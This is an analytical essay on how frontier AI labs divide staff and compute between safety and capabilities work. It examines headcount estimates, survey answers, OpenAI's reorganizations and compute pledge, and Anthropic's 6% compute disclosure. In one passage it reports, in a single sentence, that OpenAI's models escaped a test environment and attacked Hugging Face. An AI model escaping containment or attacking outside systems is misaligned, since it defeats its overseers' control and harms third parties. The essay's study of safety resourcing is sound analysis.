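# How large should an AI lab's safety staff be relative to its capabilities staff? The evidence

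## What the staffing question asks and who counts as safety staff

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each divides its people and computing power between making models more capable and keeping them from doing harm, and few have said publicly how they choose the split. Some critics think safety is badly understaffed. Others think the labs have it about right, or that the number of safety staff matters much less than what those people have the power to do. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much an extra researcher achieves, and partly about definitions, because "safety staff" can mean one research group or people spread over half a dozen departments.

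### How the work divides

Capabilities staff are the people whose main job is to make models more capable or cheaper to run. They gather training data, design and supervise large training runs, and look for ways to get more out of the same hardware. Safety staff are the people whose main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from the lab's models, and their work varies widely.

Alignment researchers study how to train a model to do what its developers intend, and how to tell whether the training worked. Interpretability researchers try to read the computations inside a model, because they think good behavior in tests is weak evidence about behavior elsewhere. Other staff test for dangerous capabilities, for example whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A lab's safety framework, its published policy on such capabilities, sets out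 what these staff test for and what the lab does if they find it. Engineers build safeguards, such as classifiers and monitors, that run while a model is in use.

Abuse response is closer to shift work than to research. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, advertised for a *Manager, Safety Operations* to work on site in Bastrop, Texas. The job included weekend cover and possible exposure to violent threats and pornography. That manager and a researcher who studies the internals of neural networks could not do each other's work, but both may count as safety staff.

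Security and policy staff are borderline cases. Security engineers keep outsiders from stealing a trained model. This matters for safety because a thief could remove the safeguards, but a lab would want to protect such a valuable asset anyway. Policy staff may write the safety framework or lobby against regulation, and sometimes the same office does both. Most of the remaining employees work in sales, finance, law, recruiting and operations, or build products on top of the models. The product engineers are technical staff, but many do neither safety nor capabilities work in the sense used here.

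One job can also span several of these categories. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described the work of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's departing head of safety systems, as covering model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities.

People who classify research papers face the same difficulty. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) classed 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, about one in eight, as safety and reliability research. Their definition covers the whole life of a product, including its use by customers. An earlier dataset by Delaney and colleagues, on which they drew, covered only technical research on safety before release. The wider definition adds harms such as misinformation and bad medical advice,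 though Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with such high-stakes areas. Widening the definition could increase a count of staff much more than a count of papers, since people who run safeguards or close abusive accounts have little reason to publish.

### Three measures, and an invented lab

Three measures recur in the debate:

- **Headcount share** is safety staff divided by a stated total, either all employees or technical staff only.
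- **Safety compute share** is the part of research compute that goes to safety work. Research compute is the computing power a lab uses to develop models, as opposed to serving customers.
- **Budget share** is safety's part of a stated total of spending, on salaries and computing together.

Take an invented lab with 4,000 employees, of whom 1,500 are technical. It has 80 safety researchers and 120 safeguards engineers. Its headcount share depends on two choices, who goes on top of the fraction and who goes underneath:

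| Who counts as safety staff | Share of all 4,000 employees | Share of 1,500 technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| 80 researchers | 2% | 5% |
| 80 researchers and 120 safeguards engineers | 5% | 13% |

Both 2% and 13% are accurate figures for the share of this lab's staff who work on safety, so a critic can cite the first and the lab's press office the second. The ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff is a third figure. If 500 of the technical staff do capabilities work and the other 800 build products and infrastructure, that ratio is 40%, or two safety staff for every five capabilities staff. This is the closest of the three to what people usually want to know, but outsiders can seldom calculate it because it also requires a count of capabilities staff.

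The other two measures can differ from headcount. Suppose each employee costs the lab $500,000 a year, for a total of $2 billion, and research compute costs another $3 billion. Safety work gets 3% of the compute. The 200 safety staff cost $100 million and their compute costs $90 million, so safety's share of the $5 billion budget is 3.8%. The compute measure also leaves out some safety spending. For example, a classifier that screens every customer conversation runs on the hardware that serves customers, so its cost isn't counted as research compute.

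Part-time work can be measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full working time, so two half-time people count as one. If each of the 1,300 technical staff outside the two safety groups spent two hours of a forty-hour week on safety, the lab would have 65 FTEs of safety work from people who are not included in any count of safety staff.

### What a ratio leaves out

Even if everyone agreed that the invented lab's share is 13%, we couldn't conclude from that whether it should be 5% or 30%. A recommendation also requires a claim about what the staff achieve and a claim about how much safety is enough.

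The measure of achievement that matters for a hiring decision is the marginal return, which is the extra safety gained from one more person or one more unit of compute. It can differ sharply from the average. If *S*(*n*) is the safety that *n* people produce, the average return is *S*(*n*)/*n* and the marginal return is *S*(*n*+1) − *S*(*n*). Suppose the 80 researchers find 400 serious flaws a year before release, or five each. The lab hires 20 more and the total rises to 440. The average only falls to 4.4, but the new hires added just two each. Whether the lab was right to hire them depends on what two flaws are worth and what else the money could have bought, such as more compute for the original 80.

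The marginal return can also exceed the average. If none of the 80 understood biology, the first biologist might uncover a whole class of danger that the others couldn't test for. The average return therefore doesn't show whether a lab should keep hiring.

"Enough" safety staff can mean several things, which lead to different staffing levels. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting that Singapore held in May 2026, sets the aim of investing enough for safety research to keep pace with advances in capabilities. This standard is about relative speed and doesn't specify what share of staff should work on safety. A lab that doubled both its safety and capabilities staff would keep the same ratio but could still fail the standard if AI tools sped up capabilities work more than safety work.

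A second reading sets an absolute standard, under which a lab has enough safety staff when the risk from its models falls below some stated level, however many people that takes. Economists would more naturally say that a lab should increase spending on safety until the last dollar there does as much good as the last dollar anywhere else. The answer then depends on whose good counts, since a lab that weighs only its own losses will stop earlier than one that weighs everybody's.

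The right size for a safety staff may also depend on what a lab discovers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes setting thresholds in advance that specify which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks. If a lab crosses one, policy would encourage it to move compute and talent out of that work and into spreading existing capabilities more widely or making further automation safer. On this view, no single ratio is always right, because a modest safety staff that is adequate before a lab crosses a threshold could be far too small afterward.

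### Work that serves both ends

Every count so far classifies each person's work as either safety or capabilities, but much of it is both. The standard example is training a model to follow instructions. After its first stage of training, a model only continues the text it receives. To turn it into an assistant, labs have people compare its answers, then train it toward the answers those people prefer. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes the model more likely to follow instructions and less likely to produce abuse, but it also makes the model far more useful and therefore easier to sell. Interpretability research can also serve both purposes, because someone who can locate a behavior inside a model may be able to strengthen or suppress it.

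*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide aimed partly at capabilities researchers, treats this overlap as an opportunity. It disputes the common view that making AI safer makes it less capable, and outlines projects that advance both. People who expect alignment to be very hard tend to be less enthusiastic. Some of them regard most of this work as capabilities research labeled as safety, and would leave it out of any safety count.

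Suppose another 60 people at the invented lab train models to follow instructions. Counting all of them as safety staff raises safety staff's share of technical staff from 13% to 17%, and counting them at half time raises it to 15%. A definition by main job classifies each person by what the lab hired them to do. This is workable, but the lab could change the classification by redescribing the job.

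Who counts as safety staff depends on the purpose of the count. If the aim is to estimate how much safety work gets done, dual-purpose work should be included but given less weight. Most of it should be left out when measuring how much a lab gives up for safety, because the lab would have done that work anyway for commercial reasons. Arguments about whether a lab's share of safety staff is high often mix up these two aims.

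### A separate team or everyone's job

Labs also disagree about where safety staff belong in the organization. OpenAI has reorganized repeatedly. Its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than humans, dissolved in May 2024 when its leader Jan Leike left, according to Gizmodo's timeline. In July 2026, WIRED reported, the company put its safety teams under a single vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese. Stan counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research lead.

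A month later, a dispute arose over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, and OpenAI replied that it had not (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In both accounts, different senior people now lead on biology and on cybersecurity. OpenAI added that all of these leaders report to its head of safety. Whether the team still exists therefore depends partly on what counts as a team, and a headcount taken from the organization chart would be ambiguous for the same reason.

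The case for embedding safety staff in other teams begins with speed and access. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in the July memo that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened. A separate group that sees a model only when it is nearly finished can do little except object. People who work alongside the training team can change the data or the reward while that is still easy, and they know the system well enough to see where it may fail.

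Musk went further after xAI's safety team left, answering critics by saying that safety is everyone's job. According to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, he argued that separate safety departments are often "fake", that they exist to reassure outsiders, and that Tesla and SpaceX build the world's safest cars and rockets without a massive safety department. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because both companies face independent checks from American regulators, who can order a recall of Tesla's cars and withhold a launch license from SpaceX.

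The case for a separate team is that people set safety work aside when it conflicts with a deadline in the same job. Most engineering improves a model's average performance, while safety is largely about rare worst cases. These don't affect sales figures until they happen, and few people keep looking for them unless their manager rewards it. A separate team can also compare risks across subjects. Constantin said of the Preparedness change that no single team now has the whole picture. And people can more easily advise against a release when their own manager isn't the one trying to ship it.

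xAI offers some support for this side. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, judged the safety situation there to be quite bad. One former employee said "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company", in a remark that The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* took from The Verge. That is one unnamed person who had left, so it can't carry much alone, but it describes what the advocates of separate teams predict: a duty that belongs to everyone and that nobody performs.

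OpenAI's history is harder to interpret, but it shows that a dedicated safety team is not sufficient. Leike had a separate team with a name and a public mission, and it still lost out. When he resigned, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). People usually cite this in favor of stronger safety teams, but it is also close to what Musk says happens to separate teams. OpenAI's Preparedness team still existed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

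The two cases seem to fit different kinds of work. Work on training methods and safeguards benefits from being close to the people building the model, while dangerous-capability testing and advice on release benefit from being separate from them. In either arrangement, where safety staff work in the organization probably matters less than whether someone responsible for safety can delay a release and has the compute to find out if a delay is warranted.

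The count, though, depends a good deal on which department people are assigned to. If the invented lab moved its 120 safeguards engineers into product teams to do the same work, a count based on the safety department would fall from 13% of technical staff to 5%. A lab could raise its count just as easily by relabeling product engineers as safety staff.

Evidence for one split over another might come from public counts of staff, disclosures about compute, comparisons of safety results across labs, estimates of what an additional researcher achieves, economic models, estimates of the work that needs doing, and the record of other hazardous industries. Proposals for a minimum share draw on all of these and also need a way for outsiders to check that a lab complies.

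## What is publicly known about safety headcount

Frontier labs do not regularly report how many safety staff they employ. The public figures come from a newspaper column, a survey in which most companies responded without giving numbers, an estimate of the whole research field, and a remark at a trial. The figures for OpenAI alone range from 15 people to about 200, mainly because they include different groups of people.

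### Olson's count of four labs

The broadest recent count comes from Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of her column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees between them, so safety staff made up 3.4% of the total. In the column, Olson called her staffing figures "a rough estimate" and thought they pointed to "a disturbing imbalance".

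About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Mentat adds that Olson did not disclose her counting method or define "safety".

The total is less precise than it looks. More than half of it is a round number for one company, and an error of 25 people in that number would move the overall share by about 0.2 percentage points. Errors of that size don't change the general picture. For the true share to reach 10%, Olson would have had to miss about two-thirds of the safety staff, which is probably too many to explain by ordinary counting mistakes. A much wider definition might bring the share to 10% if it included security engineers, abuse response and everyone in policy. But people whose main job is safety, in anything like the usual sense, probably make up a single-digit percentage of these companies' employees.

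It is much less safe to conclude that the labs have almost thirty capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, because the 11,000 includes salespeople, lawyers, recruiters and product engineers. If half of the 11,000 were technical staff, the same 373 people would be 6.8% of the technical staff, and the ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff would be higher still. Olson also called investment in safety roles "a rounding error" beside the money that goes into making AI more powerful. That may well be true, but a headcount can't establish a claim about budgets.

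There is some support for the OpenAI figure. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, described the company's safety groups at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in spring 2026. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, an entry in live coverage of the trial, lists the groups he named:

- a safety systems team, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- the Preparedness team, which handles the company's safety framework
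- an alignment team, which helps train models to fit human values
- a model policy team, which writes the document that sets out how models should behave
- other teams that focus on investigations

The total matches Olson's figure, which is reassuring, though both numbers may have come from the company. Kolter's list is more useful than the total because it shows how broad the definition is. It includes dual-purpose work, such as training models to fit human values and writing the rules for their behavior. A count of only the people studying how advanced AI might escape human control would leave out a large part of the 200.

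In March 2026 Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to MetaSignal Daily's *Daily AI News* (2026). That implies a little over 4,000 employees at the time of Olson's column, and a safety share of somewhat under 5%. If the safety staff stayed at 200 while the company grew to 8,000, the share would fall to 2.5%. To keep the share steady, OpenAI would have to hire nearly 200 more safety staff in about nine months.

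If OpenAI had about 4,250 employees and 200 safety staff, the other three labs had 173 safety staff among about 6,750 employees, or 2.6%. OpenAI would then have had a higher safety share than the other three combined, even though they include Anthropic, which says it began as a safety research lab. This is possible, because xAI and a large Google DeepMind could pull the average down while Anthropic's share stayed high. The OpenAI figure may instead rest on a broader definition of safety staff than the others. Without Olson's method there is no way to tell, so her count is weak evidence for ranking the labs against each other.

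### What companies said when asked

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has surveyed AI companies about their safety staff. It asked each company with teams focused primarily on technical safety research to name those teams, describe their missions, and give the approximate number of full-time equivalent technical staff on each. Technical staff means researchers and research engineers, each counted once, under their primary team. The institute also asked companies to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing users from talking a model out of its rules, from longer-term research, such as interpretability.

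This is a better definition than most. It prevents double counting, and it would let a reader remove the product work if they wanted to. It does leave out policy staff and people who handle abuse reports, and it doesn't ask for total technical staff, so even complete answers would need a denominator from somewhere else. In practice few companies have given a number at all:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
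|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Described teams, no number | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| Anthropic | No survey response | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey response | Left this question blank | Left this question blank |
| Meta | No survey response | No survey response | Named teams, no number |
| xAI | Three and one, in two teams | Left this question blank | No survey response |
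| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Confidential | 20 to 30, in three teams | "10+", in one team |

The first column draws on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), which records who replied. The later answers are in the institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Participation has improved, from three of seven companies in July 2025 to five of nine a year later, but the answers to this question have not. Anthropic used the same wording in both of its responses, in December 2025 and July 2026. It wrote that, in keeping with its origin as a safety lab, it had "multiple teams working on AI safety research", and listed alignment science, interpretability, a team that probes models for dangerous abilities, and safeguards.

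The missing answers about safety headcount are only slight evidence that the numbers wouldn't impress the expert panel that grades the companies. In the *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the form that Anthropic filled in, the Future of Life Institute told companies that they could skip any difficult or inconvenient question, that they should not share confidential information, and that it planned to publish every response in full. A company might withhold a number because it is embarrassingly small, because it doesn't want competitors to know how it deploys its researchers, or because it expects critics to dispute any definition it chose. But the institute also described the survey as a chance to showcase safety practices to the panel, so a lab with an impressive number had a reason to give it.

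xAI is an awkward case for anyone who thinks small numbers explain the silence. It is the only American company to have answered with figures, and they came to four people. Three worked on a mixture of longer-term research and practical protections, and one worked on product safety. Olson's two or three is in the same range. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there at all.

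Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported half as many safety staff in July 2026 as in December 2025, but it may have counted different teams. In December it listed three teams, for evaluation, safety and post-training. Post-training is the stage at which a lab turns a raw model into a useful assistant, and much of it is capabilities work. In July Z.ai named only a "Safety Center" that handled immediate product safety. Leaving out the post-training team could account for the whole fall, but Z.ai may also have cut its safety staff. The two answers are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and one of the figures, "10+", has no upper limit.

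### An estimate of the whole field

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese listed organizations that work on AI safety, including companies, nonprofits and university groups, and estimated the number of full-time-equivalent staff at each. His estimates add up to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, compared with his estimate of 400 altogether in 2022.

McAleese's exact figure for technical staff was 604. A growth curve from his earlier work had predicted 484 for 2025, about 20% lower. He called 604 the "true value" for this comparison, but it is a sum of his own estimates, so the gap doesn't show how far the curve was from an actual headcount. He also fitted new curves, which gave annual growth of 24% in the number of technical organizations and 21% in technical FTEs.

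The rise from 400 to 1,100 people in three years is growth of 40% a year, about twice the rate of his technical curve. Perhaps non-technical work such as policy and advocacy grew much faster than research. The later list may also be more complete, since a researcher who returns to a subject after three years is likely to know of more organizations. In the staffing debate, people cite the field's growth as a sign that safety is catching up, but some of that growth may be the result of better counting.

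McAleese's numbers for the labs are low. He gave Google DeepMind 30 technical FTEs and OpenAI 15, the same number he gave David Krueger's academic group. One reader was surprised by how small the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were. McAleese said that one of his methods was to estimate how many people an organization would need to produce its research agenda and output. He included teams that work full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability. He conceded that he might be underestimating the labs, which had grown rapidly, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

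Both limitations lower the estimate. A method based on published research misses people whose work stays inside the company, such as those who build the monitors that run on customer traffic or test an unreleased model for biological risks. Counting only full-time safety staff excludes everyone who splits their week between safety and other work. The estimate for OpenAI is therefore best understood as the size of its visible safety research group, while Kolter's 200 is closer to the number of people whose job has a safety purpose. If McAleese had used 200 for OpenAI, his technical total for the field would have risen by 31%, from 604 to 789, and similar corrections for the other labs would have raised it further.

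His list gives each organization's founding date, its closing date if it has shut, and a single FTE figure. This is enough to track how many organizations exist, but not whether a team inside a lab is growing or shrinking, which is what most people arguing about the labs want to know.

The growth rate still allows a rough comparison. At 21% a year, technical safety staff across the field would double in a little over three and a half years. OpenAI planned to nearly double its whole workforce, to 8,000, by the end of 2026. If its 200 safety staff grew at the field's rate over the year, it would have 242, or 3% of the company. Even safety hiring that is fast by the field's standards could therefore leave safety with a shrinking share of the company.

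### Departures and reorganizations

The best-known report of a change in safety headcount comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He told Fortune in August 2024 that the company had once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, and that departures had reduced them to about 16. Kokotajlo had a good view of the group as an insider, but he had left over concerns about the company's conduct, and the figures depend on his recollection of who counted. They fit McAleese's estimate of 15 the following year. A year after the departures, the Future of Life Institute was still advising OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity".

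Kokotajlo's figures and Kolter's can both be right. A group concerned with the long-term dangers of AGI could have lost half its members while the company hired many more people to build classifiers, run evaluations and investigate misuse. Whether OpenAI's safety staff shrank or grew after 2024 would then depend on who counts as safety staff. Nobody has published a broad count for 2024, so outsiders can't check whether this is what happened.

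Losses at one lab aren't necessarily losses to the field either. Jan Leike moved to Anthropic after he resigned from OpenAI, which lowered one company's count and raised the other's by the same amount. Lilian Weng, who ran OpenAI's safety systems team until 2024, went on to the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Olson's count doesn't include that company, so comparing the same four labs over time would show her as a departure even if she kept working on safety.

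Reorganizations are harder to interpret, because people can stay while their team disappears. The first of several at OpenAI ended the Superalignment team, which the company had launched with a pledge of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes the later ones. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. A Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". Kolter said at the trial that other teams were doing some of the research that the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams had done, which leaves open how much of the work stopped.

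A count of safety teams would show each of these changes as a loss, even though the number of safety staff might not have changed. Neither number directly measures how much safety work people do. When a team closes, its members may keep the same projects, or they may gradually move to whatever work their new manager needs. That gradual move reduces safety work, but a count would show it only if someone asked each person how they now spend their time.

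OpenAI's merger of safety into research in July 2026 makes counting harder still, because outsiders can no longer treat the safety organization as a unit. According to Mark Chen's memo, the merger was meant to give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in model, product and launch decisions. If it succeeds, more people will do some safety work and fewer will work only on safety, so a count by main job could fall while the total hours spent on safety rise. The count could also stay the same while those hours fall, if safety researchers keep their titles but spend more of their time getting the next model ready.

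Even a company's own description of its safety teams can quickly go out of date, as the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team shows. OpenAI's reply to the December 2025 survey did not list Preparedness among its safety teams and projects. Its reply in the July 2026 edition listed Preparedness first and named Johannes Heidecke as one of two leaders of its safety work. By the end of that month Heidecke was leaving, and the Financial Times later reported that the Preparedness team was gone.

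OpenAI denied this, and the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article on August 18. Her account suggests that the number of people barely changed, since nobody appeared to have lost a job. In either case, headcounts taken in June and August could be the same and not reveal the change in who oversees the risks.

Kolter's figure of 200 predates the merger and the Preparedness dispute. Using it for OpenAI at the end of 2026 means assuming that neither these events nor the hiring drive changed the headcount much.

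### Counting papers instead of people

Labs publish research but not staff lists, so several people have used the safety share of a lab's publications as a substitute for the safety share of its staff. The data are public, so anyone can repeat the count, including for past years. However, the share of papers may not reflect the share of staff.

The one-in-eight share of papers that Strauss and colleagues found is more than three times the 3.4% of employees that Olson found, but the figures don't conflict. Strauss and colleagues included universities in their sample and used a broad definition. They also counted papers, which leaves out employees who never write one, such as recruiters and salespeople, while Olson's total includes them.

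*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to measure the share of research that goes to safety, looking only at AI companies. The author thinks this share should be very high but does not argue for that in the piece. The analysis starts from a ranking that the author's acquaintances generally believe, which puts Anthropic first and Google DeepMind level with OpenAI. The author published the code and describes the result as an accurate measurement of something whose link to the real quantity of interest is doubtful.

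That caution seems right, mainly for commercial reasons. A lab has a strong incentive to keep a cheaper training method secret, but it loses little and gains some reputation by publishing a new way to detect deception in models. Safety will therefore tend to make up a larger share of a lab's papers than of its research.

The invented lab from earlier shows how large the effect can be. It has 80 safety researchers and 500 capabilities staff, so safety researchers are 14% of the two groups combined. Suppose each person produces one paper's worth of results a year. The lab publishes 60 of the 80 safety results but only 60 of the 500 capabilities results, because the other capabilities results would help competitors. Safety is then half of its published research. If the lab stops publishing capabilities results, safety's share rises to 100%, even though its staffing is unchanged.

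Counting papers can also understate a lab's safety staff. People who run safeguards publish little, and a lab may withhold its most serious safety work, such as a test showing exactly how a model could help make a pathogen. Papers also differ in how much work they take, from perhaps two people for a month to thirty people for a year.

Publication share is more informative about a single lab over time, provided its policy on what to publish hasn't changed. If a lab's safety papers fell sharply while its capabilities papers continued as before, that would be a reason to ask whether people had left. Counting the distinct employees who wrote safety papers in a given year may be more useful than counting the papers. It would give a rough minimum for the number of people who did some safety research, regardless of how much capabilities work the lab kept secret, but it would not show how much of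 their time they spent on that research.

### Company filings

American securities rules require a listed company to describe its workforce, including its headcount, where this is material to understanding the business. OpenAI had confidentially filed for a listing by July 2026, according to The Next Web. A company must make such a filing public at least 15 days before it starts marketing its shares to investors.

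An official total would settle the denominator for headcount share, which for now rests on press reports, but it would not supply the numerator. The rules don't require a breakdown by function, and companies that give one usually choose their own categories, such as "research and development", which would combine safety and capabilities researchers. If a company did choose to report its safety staff separately, the figure would be more credible than a survey answer, because investors can sue over a materially false statement in a filing. They would have a much weaker case if the company had only used a generous definition of safety and stated it beside the number.

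## What is publicly known about safety's share of compute

Compute should be easier to count than safety staff, because a lab schedules every large job on its chips and so has records of what ran and for how long. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). But such records don't show whether a job was for safety, and only two frontier labs appear to have given a figure for safety's share. OpenAI promised 20% in 2023, and Anthropic reported about 6% in 2026. The two figures are percentages of different things, and the 6% is probably the larger commitment.

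### The wording of OpenAI's pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist at the time. It promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The words "to date" limit the promise to compute OpenAI had by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of the company's compute from then on.

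The base is a little vague, since "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The rate is much vaguer. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If one year's use of everything OpenAI had in July 2023 is 100 units, the possibilities compare as follows:

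| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Under the most generous reading, the total compute is four times as large as under either of the others. Timing would also matter to a team planning large experiments, because under the last reading it would have very little compute until July 2026.

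### Why a share of a fixed stock shrinks

A lab's compute grows quickly, so a promise about a fixed stock soon becomes a small part of the whole. If total compute multiplies by *g* each year, a pledge of *p* percent of the original stock is worth *p*/*g*ᵗ percent of the total after *t* years. With compute tripling every year, the pledge shrinks like this:

| Years after July 2023 | Total compute (July 2023 = 100) | 20% of the original stock, as a share of the total | 5% of the original stock, as a share of the total |
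|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 300 | 7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 900 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The generous reading comes to about 1.1% of all the compute OpenAI would use over the four years, and the 5% reading comes to less than 0.3%.

Tripling is a reasonable assumption. Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimated that OpenAI's compute spending grew about threefold a year. Its stock of chips may have grown faster than its spending, since a dollar tends to buy more computing each year. If the stock grew fourfold a year, the 20% would fall to 0.3% of the total after three years.

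By this arithmetic, OpenAI could delay the work and still honor the pledge with a much smaller share of its compute. Suppose it had pledged 20 units in total. Delivering them in the first year would take 20% of its compute at the start of the year and 7% by the end. Delivering them in the fourth year would take 0.7% at the start and about 0.25% by the end.

With the fixed amount of compute in the pledge, a team could keep running the same experiments on models from 2023, no matter how much compute the rest of the company has. But to know whether its methods work on the newest models, the team has to test them on those models, which usually take more compute to train and study. An allocation that doesn't grow would limit the team to smaller or older systems.

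### What the Superalignment team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between resets, but the sources said executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, were involved in the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

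The sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Another said it had existed from the beginning. If the shortage mostly followed the boardroom fight, the team may have lost its compute because it lost Sutskever, the only member with enough standing to win arguments over allocation. A shortage from the start would be stronger evidence that OpenAI never planned to deliver the compute quickly.

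These sources were all anonymous, and most were presumably sympathetic to the team. Their central claim is still fairly solid, because several people agreed on it, OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, and Leike wrote under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received 1% to 2% of the company's compute. The team lasted about ten months. If OpenAI's compute was tripling every year, 20% of the original stock would have been about 8% of the total by the end of that time, and 5% would have been about 2%. The team's share was therefore far below the 20% reading throughout, and below the 5% reading until perhaps the last weeks. OpenAI could have been on schedule to keep its pledge only if it meant to deliver most of the compute later.

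OpenAI gave a different defense in a 2024 reply to questions from US senators. It wrote that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", rather than to one team, and that it continued to uphold the commitment. Altman made the same argument in public.

The original announcement partly supports him. In it, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its chief bet in basic research but said it expected many teams to contribute. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also described an approach that put much more weight on testing models in development, so compute the team wanted may have gone to that kind of safety work.

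The announcement dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but the reply to the senators described it as being for "AI safety", a much wider category that could include content filters and routine product tests. The reply gave no figure for the compute delivered so far. Because the four years run until July 2027 and the pledge set no schedule, outsiders have no way to disprove OpenAI if it says it is keeping its promise.

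Another argument on OpenAI's side is that the roughly 25 people left on the team when the company disbanded it would have struggled to make good use of a fifth of a frontier lab's compute in their first year. Starting small and building up would have been sensible. But the team was asking for more compute than it got, so the limit at the time was what executives would approve.

### Anthropic's 6%

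Anthropic's figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published on September 17, 2026, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. The document covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute.

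Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety research in the week of July 13–20. The company considers this conservative, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure. Anthropic did not count work that improves both capabilities and safety as safety research, and it left out a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers.

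Safety's share could change a lot depending on how mixed-purpose work is counted. Under Anthropic's rule, none of the compute for training models to follow instructions would count toward the 6%. The company's total for mixed-purpose work isn't public. If it were 10% of research compute, counting half of it would raise safety's share to 11%, and counting all of it would raise the share to 16%.

The strict rule suits Anthropic's purpose, which was to show how fast AI development is moving. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend a similar rule for any future limit on capabilities compute. They would rather misclassify some harmless work as capabilities than let real capabilities work escape the limit, because companies would have an incentive to reframe their work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute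 Reallocation*, also count work that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities. Such a rule, like a count of staff, is better for measuring what a lab gives up for safety than how much safety work gets done.

The classifiers don't run on research compute, so leaving them out keeps the fraction consistent. The alternative is to include them and divide by all of the company's compute. If research took half of that total and classifiers took 2%, safety research would be 3% of the total and safety as a whole 5%.

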